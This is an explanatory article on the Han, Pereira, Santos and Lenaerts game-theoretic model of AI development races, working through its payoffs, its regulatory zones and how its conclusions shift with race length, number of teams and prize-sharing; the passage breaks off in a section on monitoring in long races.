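# Using Computational Models to Decide Which AI Projects Need Stricter Regulation

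## The proposal to sort AI projects by modelling

There are far more artificial intelligence (AI) projects than governments can supervise closely. Some researchers propose that regulators use computational models, which include both simulations and numerical estimates of risk, to decide which projects need strict rules and which need few. The Anh Han of Teesside University in England published the best-known version of this proposal in 2020 with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, who work in Lisbon and Brussels. They modelled competition between AI developers mathematically and identified the conditions under which regulation helps, has no effect or does harm.

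The case for sorting AI projects is that any single standard would suit some of them badly. If every project has to meet a strict standard, an app that tags holiday photographs goes through the same testing as software that steers a missile, and useful work is delayed or never finished. *Does regulating artificial intelligence save humanity or just stifle innovation*, a 2017 article in The Conversation, made this argument and added that the burden falls most heavily on small businesses and individuals, who are less able to handle compliance than large companies. If every project has to meet only a light standard, the missile software gets as little testing as the photograph app. A harmless project placed under strict rules is a false alarm, and a dangerous one that escapes them is a miss. A regulator that applies strict rules to more projects will have fewer misses but more false alarms.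 To reduce both, it needs a way to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Opinion about the danger is a poor guide. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts warned in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 research agenda, that a strong belief in the risk may lead to overregulation, and a weak one may lead developers to leave out precautions.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies and customers rely on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a regulator could easily have loan-approval software redesigned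 while two banks are trying it out, but may learn that it turns away sound borrowers only after two hundred banks depend on it.

Collingridge himself advised proceeding by trial and error, in small steps, with technologies flexible enough to alter later. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) drew a different lesson from the same dilemma in *To regulate or not*, the preprint of the 2020 paper. They argued that theory has to make up for the current lack of data on the race to develop AI. A model can at least show which outcomes are possible under which conditions, and how a given policy would affect them.

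### How the proposal arose, and what the press made of it

The work began with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which divided $2 million from Elon Musk among ten research projects in July 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists $224,747 for Han, who hoped the project might lead to model-based advice on timely regulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), the aim was to find rewards and penalties that keep developers to safety precautions "without undue restrictions that would slow down development". The abstract does not list ranking projects as an aim.

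The 2019 agenda turned that aim into questions about how the number of rival teams, their beliefs about the danger and their unequal abilities change the way a race ends. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first, but the teams in their model did not adapt their behaviour over time. Han and colleagues wanted to know which habits would spread. Their preprint followed in July 2019, and at the end they called the new model "directly useful for policy makers and researchers". The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2020 under a more careful title, in which "the race for AI supremacy" had become "an idealised AI race". Han and colleagues call their model DSAIR, after "domain supremacy through AI"; "race model" is a plainer name for it.

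Publicity for the work was less careful. In December 2020, Teesside University's *Desire to win the AI race could compromise safety* (2020) carried the team's warning that the race could endanger safety "without tighter regulations", although the paper finds that tighter rules help only under some conditions. Three months later, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts wrote about the work for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They said they had simulated "hypothetical AI races" to find out which ones a regulator should deal with first, and they advised regulators to consider how long each race was likely to last. The Next Web republished the article in April 2022 under a headline that referred to projects instead of races, *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022). Lifewire's *How AI Could Monitor Its Dangerous Offspring* went further,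 saying that AI itself could identify the kinds of research project that need tighter rules.

The tool is a mathematical model of a race between developers, with a computer simulation attached. It isn't an AI system and it doesn't sort research projects, so that last claim is wrong on both counts. A user supplies a few figures, such as how much faster a careless developer moves than a careful one and how likely carelessness is to end in disaster. The model then shows how developers would tend to behave in a race with those features and whether they would be better off behaving differently. The competitors are imaginary. In the preprint's main runs there are 100 of them, precautions cost 1 unit a round and the winner's prize is 10,000 units. None of these figures comes from a real company, and the model has never been used to score a list of real projects.

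Sorting projects by modelling would require the information that Collingridge thought would be missing. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a short survey of the field, Han (2023) concedes that even a regulator who knows how long a race will last must still estimate the risk and the gain from cutting corners, and that the data for those estimates are usually not available at an early stage. A regulator can therefore use the race model to work out which quantities matter and what would follow from particular values of them, but the values themselves have to come from another source.

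### What a regulator might sort, and by what means

The change from "races" to "projects" in the headlines matters because a regulator could apply its rules to several different things, and a conclusion about one does not carry over to another.

- **A research project.** University ethics committees already review these before the work starts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) includes six mock proposals in AI and data science for such committees to practise on. The committees have trouble with the real ones, according to a study that Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* (2022) reported, because they still look mainly at privacy and consent.
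- **A trained model**, meaning the finished system that comes out of the training process. OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example: one company trained it, and a great many others then built products on it.
- **A use**, such as choosing which job applicants to interview. Dakota Digital Academy's *Would regulation prevent AI from becoming an evil overlord* contrasts proposals to regulate AI as a tool with proposals to regulate it use by use, sector by sector.
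- **A company.** The 2019 agenda raises this possibility when it suggests heavier punishment for a team that often breaks safety rules and is close to winning.
- **A race between companies**, for instance the competition to sell the first self-driving car. This is what the race model sorts.

If regulators classify a whole race as dangerous, a careful developer in it would come under the same rules as a reckless rival. A company may also be in several races at once, and one trained model may have both harmless and dangerous uses. Races are also hard to define. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the space race had a clear end, planting a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. This is a strong objection to the idea of a single race for AI as a whole, but a weaker one for a particular product, since the first company to get a driverless taxi approved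 in a city has plainly won something. Han and colleagues accept part of the objection, noting that general AI would require solving many smaller problems, each with its own timetable, and their model does not combine races.

A regulator can sort AI projects in three broad ways. The first is to simulate developers' incentives, as in the race model, and look for competitions in which developers gain by skipping precautions. This can explain why people who know better would still skip them, but it provides no information about the inside of any particular system. The second is to measure a stand-in for risk that the regulator can observe and check, such as training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or the field of use, which the European Union's AI Act relies on heavily. Stand-ins are easy to apply, but their usefulness depends on how closely they track harm. The third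 is to estimate the harm directly by tracing the steps from a hazard to an injury or a loss and assigning a probability to each step. This comes closest to what the regulator wants to know but requires the most evidence.

### Games, payoffs and the copying of success

Simulating incentives requires some game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Such a situation is called a game, the parties are its players, and each player's result is its payoff. A strategy is a rule for choosing what to do, such as "always take precautions" or "take precautions until my rival stops".

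Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are developing the same kind of medical software for a market worth $8 million. Each can test its product thoroughly, which costs $1 million, or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, they reach the market together and split it evenly. If only one skips the tests, it arrives first and takes $6 million of the $8 million. Untested software sometimes fails, and the failures cost its maker $2 million on average. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

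| | Birch tests | Birch skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| **Alder skips tests** | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

Alder does not know what Birch will do, but it does better by skipping either way. If Birch tests, Alder earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If Birch skips, Alder earns 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Birch can reason the same way, so both skip and each earns 2, when each would have earned 3 if both had tested. A game in which individually sensible choices leave the group worse off than it need be is called a social dilemma, and this form of it is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, describes states in the same position, where both might gain from a joint pause in AI development but each is tempted to carry on while the other waits.

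The dilemma depends on the payoffs. If failures cost the maker $4 million, a company that skips tests against a careful rival earns $2 million and would do better to test. Testing is also the better choice against a careless rival, so both companies take precautions unprompted. If failures cost only $500,000, both companies still skip tests, but each earns $3.5 million, more than the $3 million each would earn if both tested.

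Suppose a regulator fines any company that skips the tests $3 million, and catches every offender. Both companies then test and earn $3 million each in all three cases. If failures cost $2 million, the fine raises each company's payoff from $2 million to $3 million. If they cost $4 million, it changes nothing, because the companies were already testing. If they cost $500,000, it lowers each company's payoff by $500,000. Whether the fine helps the companies, harms them or has no effect therefore depends on the cost of failure, which the regulator may not know. The race model has three corresponding zones in a more elaborate game. The table does not include the effects on patients.

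Haste alone therefore does not prove that there is a dilemma. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a game in which going fast is the best selfish move. Developers may be rushing because they have misjudged their own interests. KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI likewise holds that racing is not always the best strategy, even for a selfish state.

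Alder and Birch each worked out the best reply to the other in advance. Evolutionary game theory does not require players to do this. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 to explain contests between animals, which do not calculate their best replies. An animal whose way of fighting brings it more food or mates leaves more offspring, and they fight in the same way. In models of companies, strategies spread by copying instead of breeding. Each company compares its results with those of another and tends to adopt the other's strategy if the other is earning more.

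Ten companies are enough to show the effect of the payoffs in the table. Suppose nine test and one skips tests, and each meets all the others in turn. The careless company meets only careful ones and averages 4. A careful company meets eight others like itself and one careless one, and averages about 2.8. Another company notices the difference and copies the careless one. Once five companies skip tests, they average about 3.1, against 1.9 for the five that still test, so the copying continues until nobody tests and everybody earns 2. Each company gained at the moment it switched, but the average across all ten fell by about a third.

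Researchers usually add some chance to this model. Companies sometimes copy a rival that is doing worse, and occasionally they try a different strategy at random. A population can then abandon a strategy and later return to it, so Han and colleagues calculate the share of time it spends in each state over a very long run. The developers in their model always take precautions, never take them, or start with precautions and then copy whatever their rival did last.

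## How the race model separates projects that need rules from those that do not

In the race model, two developers work on the same kind of AI product over many rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (safe development) or skips them (unsafe development). Both earn a modest income from early versions of the product. The first to finish takes a much larger prize, which they split if they finish together. A race to launch driverless taxis would fit the model if the companies made a little money each year from driver-assistance software until one of them won approval for a taxi and took over the market.

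The race model is not specific to AI. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, suggest that it would also apply to drug companies tempted to cut corners in clinical trials, and mention the race for a Covid-19 vaccine.

Seven quantities describe a race. The values on the right are the ones that Han and colleagues use in their main example.

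| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for finishing first | B | 10,000 |
| Race length: rounds a safe developer needs to finish | W | 100 |
| Round benefit: income the two developers share in each round | b | 4 |
| Safety cost: price of precautions in each round | c | 1 |
| Speed advantage: how many times faster an unsafe developer moves | s | 1.5 |
| Detection probability: chance in each round that unsafe work comes to light | p_fo | 0.5 |
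| Setback risk: chance that a developer who always skips precautions loses everything | p_r | anywhere from 0 to 1 |

The prize averages 100 units per round over the race, while the round benefit is 4. A race is short when the prize per round is much larger than the round benefit, as it is here. The boundaries below apply only to short races, and long races have their own formulas.

### What each developer earns

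A safe developer moves one step a round and needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe one moves s steps a round and needs W/s rounds, so in the example it finishes after about 67 rounds instead of 100. The length of the race can also vary by chance. In the follow-up paper, the race continues after each round with a fixed probability, and a probability of 0.99 gives an average of 100 rounds.

In each round the developers divide the round benefit in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer pays the safety cost out of its part. Sometimes it comes to light that a developer has skipped precautions. Customers then avoid its product for that round and it earns nothing. Its rival takes the whole round benefit, unless the rival's own shortcuts have come to light too. The income from one round is therefore:

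- b/2 − c for a safe developer with a safe rival;
- (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c for a safe developer with an unsafe rival;
- (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) for an unsafe developer with a safe rival;
- (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 for an unsafe developer with an unsafe rival.

In the example these come to 1, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.5 units.

The prize for winning the race is 10,000 units. Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round, so they divide the prize by the number of rounds it took to win. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 units each, or 50 a round. Two unsafe developers also get 5,000 each, but after 67 rounds, or 75 a round. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one takes all 10,000 units, or 150 a round, and the safe one gets none.

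Unsafe developers may also suffer a setback, such as an accident that ruins the product, and lose everything they have earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer skips precautions, and it reaches p_r for a developer that always skips them. A developer that is always unsafe therefore keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − p_r of its earnings. The next table gives the resulting payoffs per round at four levels of setback risk.

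| Setback risk | Safe, with a safe rival | Safe, with an unsafe rival | Unsafe, with a safe rival | Unsafe, with an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 1.8 | 121.0 | 61.2 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 1.8 | 60.5 | 30.6 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 1.8 | 45.4 | 23.0 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

At a setback risk of 0.6, the developers are in the same position as Alder and Birch. Each earns more by skipping precautions, whether the other takes them (60.5 against 51) or skips them (30.6 against 1.8). Yet each would earn more if both took precautions (51) than if both skipped them (30.6).

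### How a way of working spreads

Each of the 100 developers in the population is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, the last being the strategy that starts with precautions and then copies the rival. When a developer compares its average payoff with another's, the chance that it takes over the other's strategy follows the Fermi rule, a formula that the field borrowed from physics:

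probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β sets how strongly earnings affect whom developers copy. If β is zero, they copy at random, and if it is very large, they always copy whoever earns more. Han and colleagues mostly use 0.1. At that value, a developer copies a rival with probability 0.5 if the two earn the same, 0.73 if the rival earns 10 units more, and 0.27 if the rival earns 10 units less.

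Suppose that 99 developers are safe, one is unsafe, and the setback risk is 0.6. The unsafe developer averages 60.5 units and the safe ones about 50.5, so a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one will copy it with a probability of 0.73. As the unsafe strategy spreads, everybody's income falls, but the unsafe developers always earn more than the remaining safe ones. Once all developers are unsafe, each earns 30.6 units, 40% less than the 51 that each earned when all were safe.

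Han and colleagues assume that developers try other strategies at random so rarely that the population settles on one strategy before anyone tries another. That leaves three possible states: all safe, all unsafe and all conditionally safe. For each pair of strategies, they calculate the probability that a single developer using one will eventually convert a population using the other. This probability would be 1 in 100 if payoffs had no influence. These probabilities determine the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run.

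The conditional strategy makes little difference. In most repeated games a strategy of this kind, often called tit for tat, protects cooperation because a player who exploits it once is punished in every later round. In a short race it cannot retaliate this way. By the time the conditional developer responds, its unsafe rival is half a step ahead, and because both then move at the same speed, the rival keeps that lead until it takes the prize. The conditional developer averages about 1.5 units a round, slightly less than the 1.8 of a developer that always takes precautions. The preprint's formulas assign it no setback risk, although it skips precautions in every round but the first. This does not affect the short-race boundaries, because the conditional developer has no prize to lose. The model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos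 and Han, 2026) has a fourth strategy, which opens with an unsafe round and then copies the rival.

### The two boundaries

Han and colleagues identify which races need rules by comparing what would be best for the developers as a group with what developers tend to do when unregulated. Each comparison gives a threshold for the setback risk.

For the group, they compare a population in which everybody is safe with one in which nobody is. Two safe developers each earn half the prize over W rounds, or B/2W a round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner and each earn sB/2W a round, of which they keep a fraction 1 − p_r. In a short race the income from individual rounds is too small to matter, so the safe population is better off when

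B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W.

Dividing both sides by B/2W leaves 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, which is the same as

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Working 1.5 times as fast is thus worth a one-in-three chance of losing everything, and no more than that.

The other comparison is about which strategy spreads, and it is harder because the answer can depend on what other developers are already doing. At a setback risk of 0.7, either strategy can sustain itself once everyone has adopted it. A developer surrounded by safe ones earns 51 if it is safe and 45.4 if it is unsafe, so it has no reason to cut corners. A developer surrounded by unsafe ones earns 23 if it is unsafe and 1.8 if it is safe, so it has no reason to start taking precautions.

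Han and colleagues settle such cases by asking which strategy is risk-dominant, meaning which would earn a developer more on average if it were equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. In a large population, a lone developer using the risk-dominant strategy is also more likely to convert everyone else than a lone developer using the other strategy would be. "Risk" here refers to a developer's uncertainty about which kind of rival it will meet, not to the chance of a setback.

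Across one meeting with each kind of rival, a safe developer earns half a prize from the safe rival and nothing from the unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns a whole prize from the safe rival and half a prize from the unsafe one, which makes three halves. It collects them s times as fast and keeps a fraction 1 − p_r. Safe development is therefore risk-dominant when

B/2W > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/2W).

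The right-hand side is 3s times the left, apart from the factor 1 − p_r, so the condition becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The number of safe developers needed to tip the population explains why this test predicts the outcome. At a setback risk of 0.7, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only when about 80 or more of the 100 are safe. Chance copying can easily bring a safe population below that level but will almost never lift an unsafe one above it, so the population is unsafe nearly all the time. At a risk of 0.9, 16 safe developers are enough, so an unsafe population doesn't last.

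### Three zones, and what a rule does in each

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds for setback risk are 0.33 and 0.78. Including the income from individual rounds changes the second only slightly, to 0.77. The long-run calculation for 100 developers agrees with these thresholds. The population is mostly unsafe at a setback risk of 0.6, while the safe and conditionally safe strategies prevail at 0.9. In the preprint, the thresholds also hold when developers respond 10 or 100 times less strongly to success.

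A project with a setback risk below 0.33 falls in the innovation zone, where unsafe development both spreads and gives developers the highest payoff. At a risk of 0.2, developers who skip precautions earn 61.2 units each, compared with 51 if they all took precautions. Those who skip them lose everything in one race out of five, but they finish every race a third sooner, which more than makes up for the losses. A rule requiring precautions would therefore cut each developer's earnings by a sixth.

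The dilemma zone covers setback risks between 0.33 and 0.78, where safe development would earn the group the most but unsafe development spreads. Developers in this zone would gain from a rule that binds all of them. At a setback risk of 0.6, for example, an effective rule raises each developer's income from 30.6 units to 51. Up to a risk of about 0.67, each developer would still gain by breaking the rule, and above that it would fear that its rivals might break it.

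The compliance zone covers risks above 0.78, where setbacks are so likely that safe development spreads unaided. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation has no effect there. This is true in the long run, but safe development may take some time to spread. At a risk of 0.9, the first developer to take precautions in an unsafe population would earn 1.8 units while its rivals earned nearly 8, and precautions would catch on only after chance had produced 16 safe developers. A temporary rule could get an industry past that point much sooner. The preprint similarly allows that encouragement may be useful in the compliance and innovation zones while developers are still experimenting and do not yet copy success reliably.

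Both boundaries move up as the speed advantage grows.

| Speed advantage | Innovation zone below | Compliance zone above | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

In the model, the dilemma zone, where rules are needed, is widest when cutting corners saves the least time. An unsafe developer needs to be only slightly faster to take the whole prize, so the temptation remains even at a speed advantage of 1.1, although the group then gains almost nothing from finishing early.

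The thresholds are also high by ordinary safety standards. A 5% chance that a project destroys its maker's whole investment would alarm most boards of directors, but with a speed advantage of 1.5, the project falls deep inside the innovation zone. It would be in the dilemma zone only if skipping precautions made developers less than about 5% faster. One reason is that the payoffs include only what developers gain and lose. A regulator therefore can't use these boundaries to identify projects with a small chance of causing a very large public disaster.

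Detection, which Han and colleagues describe as a simple form of regulation, appears in neither formula. An unsafe developer that is caught loses one round's income, at most a few units, while the prize is 10,000. If inspectors caught every unsafe round instead of none, the upper boundary in the example would fall only from 0.78 to 0.76. The preprint also covers a harsher version, in which a caught developer loses its income for several further rounds, and the short-race results stay the same. Such inspections matter much more in long races. In a short race, a rule has to affect the prize or how fast developers approach it.

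The ordering of the zones does not come only from the copying rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. In that model too, perpetual racing is sustainable when the risk is low but not when it is high. The summary adds that firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their progress.

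### Races with more than two teams

Few industries have only two competitors, and additional ones make the dilemma worse. Han and colleagues extended the model to N teams. The lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because all-safe and all-unsafe groups both divide the prize N ways. The upper boundary rises to

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N.

An unsafe team takes the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N if all N teams are unsafe. H_N is the sum of these shares. A safe team gets a share, 1/N, only when every other team is also safe. Risk dominance compares 1/N with (1 − p_r) × s × H_N, which gives the formula. For two teams, N × H_N is 2 × 1.5 = 3, as before.

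| Teams in the race | Upper boundary when s = 1.5 | Share of the risk scale left to the compliance zone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 2% |

A single unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. If one developer in ten is unsafe, a safe developer has a 10% chance of facing an unsafe competitor when it has one rival and a 34% chance when it has four. At a setback risk of 0.85, a race that would be in the compliance zone with two teams is in the dilemma zone with five. This is one of the more usable results in the paper because a regulator can count competitors much more easily than it can estimate setback risks.

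The N-team version is a little cruder than the original. In any round, either all the unsafe teams come under suspicion or none do, and a conditionally safe team drops its precautions as soon as any rival has skipped them.

### What the boundaries take for granted

All developers in the model have the same resources, pay the same price for precautions, and gain the same speed and run the same risk by skipping them. Later versions of the model include unequal developers. A developer can speed up only by skipping precautions and slow down only by taking them, so it cannot get ahead by hiring better engineers or buying more computers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed.

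The race length W stays the same whatever happens during the race. Han and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, because the discovery of unsafe work or a loss of public trust in AI could set back the whole field.

The model assumes that safe developers never suffer a setback, which is untrue of real companies. Adding the same risk of failure to every project would only make developers less likely to copy more successful ones. If every project had an additional 20% chance of failing, all payoffs would shrink by a fifth. A gap of 10 units between two developers would become 8, and the chance of copying the more successful one would drop from 0.73 to 0.69. The boundaries between zones would not move, because they depend on the ratios between payoffs. However, the setback risk would then have to measure only the *extra* risk that comes from skipping precautions. Suppose that 38% of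 careless projects fail and 10% of careful ones do. Using 0.38 as the setback risk would put the race in the dilemma zone. But careless projects succeed 62% of the time and careful ones 90%, so carelessness removes only 31% of the successes, and a setback risk of 0.31 puts the race in the innovation zone.

In the main version of the race model, a setback affects only the developer that skipped precautions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms. For short races, Han and colleagues find the same boundaries when rivals share in the loss, but they do not count losses to anyone outside the race.

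The model assumes that nobody gets the prize if an unsafe winner has an accident. The safe developer, two-thirds of the way to the finish, earns no more than if its rival had succeeded. This is a substantial assumption, because a company will often find the market open after a careless competitor has had to withdraw its product. If the safe developer took the whole prize in such cases, the safe side of the risk-dominance comparison would gain a term, p_r × B/W, and the upper boundary in the example would fall from 0.78 to 0.54. More than half of the dilemma zone would then move into the compliance zone.

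The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same 10,000 units as two safe ones, and come out ahead only because they get the money sooner. This measure suits a company that can start another race as soon as it finishes this one, but it suits a one-time race less well. Fernández Domingos and Han instead add up payoffs over the entire race. Doing the same here removes the speed advantage from both conditions. Safe development is then better for the group at almost any setback risk above zero, and it spreads on its own when that risk is above two-thirds. The innovation zone disappears, and so does the finding that rules can do harm in a short race. How much a regulator should worry about overregulation therefore depends partly on whether finishing early is valuable in itself.

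### Whether the winner takes everything

The race model's most pointedly criticized assumption is that the first to finish gets the whole prize. Han and Lenaerts, two of the model's four authors, are among the critics. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) object that existing models focus on arms races and winner-takes-all competition, although AI may develop in other ways. They cite openly available models such as Llama and Mistral, which coexist with commercial ones but differ in price, purpose and how customers run them. They add that laboratories can also cooperate, for instance by building shared safety tests or attacking one another's systems to find weaknesses. The article still describes AI development as often "winner-takes-most", so it is calling for a wider range of models rather than retracting the earlier one.

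*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI competition with competition between workers and between firms, sets out what the assumption depends on. The first developer of advanced AI might gain a decisive advantage, but not if several developers got there at about the same time, or if rivals could obtain the technology by spying, discovering it independently or waiting for it to spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a capable reasoning model and smaller versions of it suggested that leads may not last. But the final lead can be decisive even if every earlier one was short-lived, in which case the spread of technology just makes it harder to tell who will win.

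Suppose that, in the race model, the slower developer receives a fraction f of the prize when it finishes and the faster one receives the rest. The upper boundary becomes 1 − (1 + 2f)/(s × (3 − 2f)). The lower boundary does not change, because developers who work in the same way still split the prize equally.

| Slower developer's share of the prize | Upper boundary when s = 1.5 | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
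| None | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.33 | None |

If the two developers divided the final market in proportion to their speeds, as they already divide the round benefit, the slower one would get 40%, and the dilemma zone would be about a quarter of its original width. When finishing second is nearly as good as finishing first, developers have little reason to take risks that would leave them worse off as a group. A regulator that relied on the original boundaries would then intervene in many races that did not need it. For example, under the original model, a race with a setback risk of 0.6 needs rules, but safe development would spread without them if the loser's share were more than a quarter.

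The objection also affects proposals to share the profits of AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions the Windfall Clause, a scheme for distributing extraordinary AI profits more broadly, and raises the question of when such schemes would reduce competitive pressure. In a short race, this depends on who receives the money. Payments to the losing developer raise f and narrow the dilemma zone. A levy that goes to the public reduces the prize, B, for every winner alike. Because B cancels out of both boundaries of the zone, developers would be as tempted to skip precautions as before, unless the levy were so heavy that the race was no longer short.

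## Time to the prize as a criterion

The boundaries between the zones apply only to short races. In a long race, developers care more about the income they earn along the way than about the prize, and the model's policy implications change, in some cases to the opposite. A regulator therefore has to know whether a race is short or long before using the model.

### What makes a race short or long

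Han and colleagues measure a race's length by comparing the prize per round, B/W, with the benefit per round, b. Their main example is a short race, because the prize is worth 100 units per round and the benefit is only 4. The two would be equal if the same race took 2,500 rounds, and over a million rounds the prize would be worth only a hundredth of a unit per round. The same comparison can be made between the whole prize, B, and the total income the two developers would share before reaching it, W × b. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 units and the shared income is 400.

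Calendar time matters only through this comparison. Two companies that need ten years to win a $50 billion market, and share $200 million a year until then, are in a short race, because the prize is 25 times the income they will collect before the finish. Two companies that are two years away from a $1 billion contract, and already share $5 billion a year, are in a long race. The length of a round doesn't matter, because shorter rounds raise W and lower b by the same factor.

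A race can change from long to short in the model's sense, or the reverse, without taking any more or less time. With a prize of 10,000 units and 10,000 rounds to run, the prize per round is 1 unit and the race is fairly long. If the prize grows to a million units, the race becomes as short as the one in the main example. If instead good sales before the finish raise the round benefit in the main example from 4 units to 400, that race becomes long, although it still takes 100 rounds.

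### Why the model sometimes favours more risk

In a very long race the prize per round is so small that it drops out of the payoffs, and only the income from each round is left. Suppose at first that unsafe work never comes to light. Two safe developers earn b/2 − c each, and two unsafe ones earn b/2, of which they keep a fraction 1 − p_r. The developers as a group do better with precautions when

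b/2 − c > (1 − p_r) × b/2, which simplifies to p_r > 2c/b.

The right-hand side is the share of a developer's income spent on precautions. With b = 4 and c = 1, that share is half, so the group earns more from unsafe work whenever the setback risk is below 0.50.

What developers actually do depends on the conditionally safe strategy, which was nearly useless in a short race. In a long one it can retaliate. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe rival loses a little in the first round, then drops its own precautions and takes half the income for the rest of the race. Over one meeting with each kind of rival, it earns b/2 − c from its own kind and b/2 from the unsafe developer. The unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r) × b/2 from each. Conditional safety is therefore risk-dominant when

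b − c > (1 − p_r) × b, or p_r > c/b.

In the example this threshold is 0.25, half the other one. The speed advantage appears in neither formula, but it affects developers that always take precautions, because they keep losing income to a faster rival. At a speed advantage of 1.5, they prevail against unsafe developers only above 0.64.

When the setback risk is between 0.25 and 0.50, developers are more careful than their own interests warrant, the reverse of a dilemma zone. At a risk of 0.4, each would earn 1.2 units a round if nobody took precautions and 1 unit if everyone did, yet the population is unsafe only about a seventh of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in this range, but they consider only the developers' payoffs, and their recommendation may not hold once losses to the public are included.

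It also depends on how much precautions cost. If they took a tenth of a developer's income instead of half, the two thresholds would be 0.05 and 0.10, and very few projects would fall between them.

A more important problem is that the preprint's formulas give the conditionally safe developer no setback risk, so in a long race against an unsafe rival it gets the savings from unsafe work without the danger. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would get only (1 − p_r) × b/2 from that race, and conditional safety would prevail when p_r > 2c/b, which is exactly the threshold above which safety is better for the group. Without inspections, there would then be no case for encouraging risk.

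### Between the two extremes

Han and colleagues describe the two extremes, but the full payoffs also apply to races in between. The table below uses the main example's values without detection and keeps the preprint's treatment of conditionally safe developers.

| Race length (rounds) | Prize per round | Safe work pays the group more above | Conditional safety prevails above | What developers do between the two thresholds |
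|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | Take too much risk |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.70 | Take too much risk |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.62 | Take too much risk |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | Almost no gap |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Take too little risk |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Take too little risk |

The dilemma shrinks steadily as the race gets longer, with no particular change at 2,500 rounds, where the prize per round equals the round benefit. It vanishes at a little over 9,000 rounds and then reverses. This fits the preprint, which places the regime where risk-taking should be promoted beyond 10,000 rounds. For races near that length, the model gives little reason to discourage or promote risk-taking.

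In the table, as in the model, the setback risk does not depend on the length of the race, but a longer race usually gives careless work more time to go wrong. Suppose that skipping precautions carries a 0.5% chance of disaster in every round. An unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish a race of length 100, so its total risk is 28%, which puts the race in the innovation zone. In a race ten times as long, the total risk is 96%, which is well inside the compliance zone. Neither race needs a rule, but for opposite reasons, and a regulator that looked only at length would miss both reasons. The assumption that a setback wipes out all past earnings is also harder to defend in a long race. It is plausible for a start-up two years from its first product, but much less so for a company that has been paying dividends for two decades.

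### What monitoring does in a long race

Detection, which barely matters in a short race, matters a great deal in a long one, where the income from each round is nearly all there is. If p_fo is the chance that unsafe work comes to light in a given round, two unsafe developers together lose the round benefit whenever both are caught, and the threshold for the group becomes

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b × (1 − p_fo²)).

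The threshold for conditional safety is always half of this. The next table shows both thresholds for a very long race, together with the threshold for developers that always take precautions.

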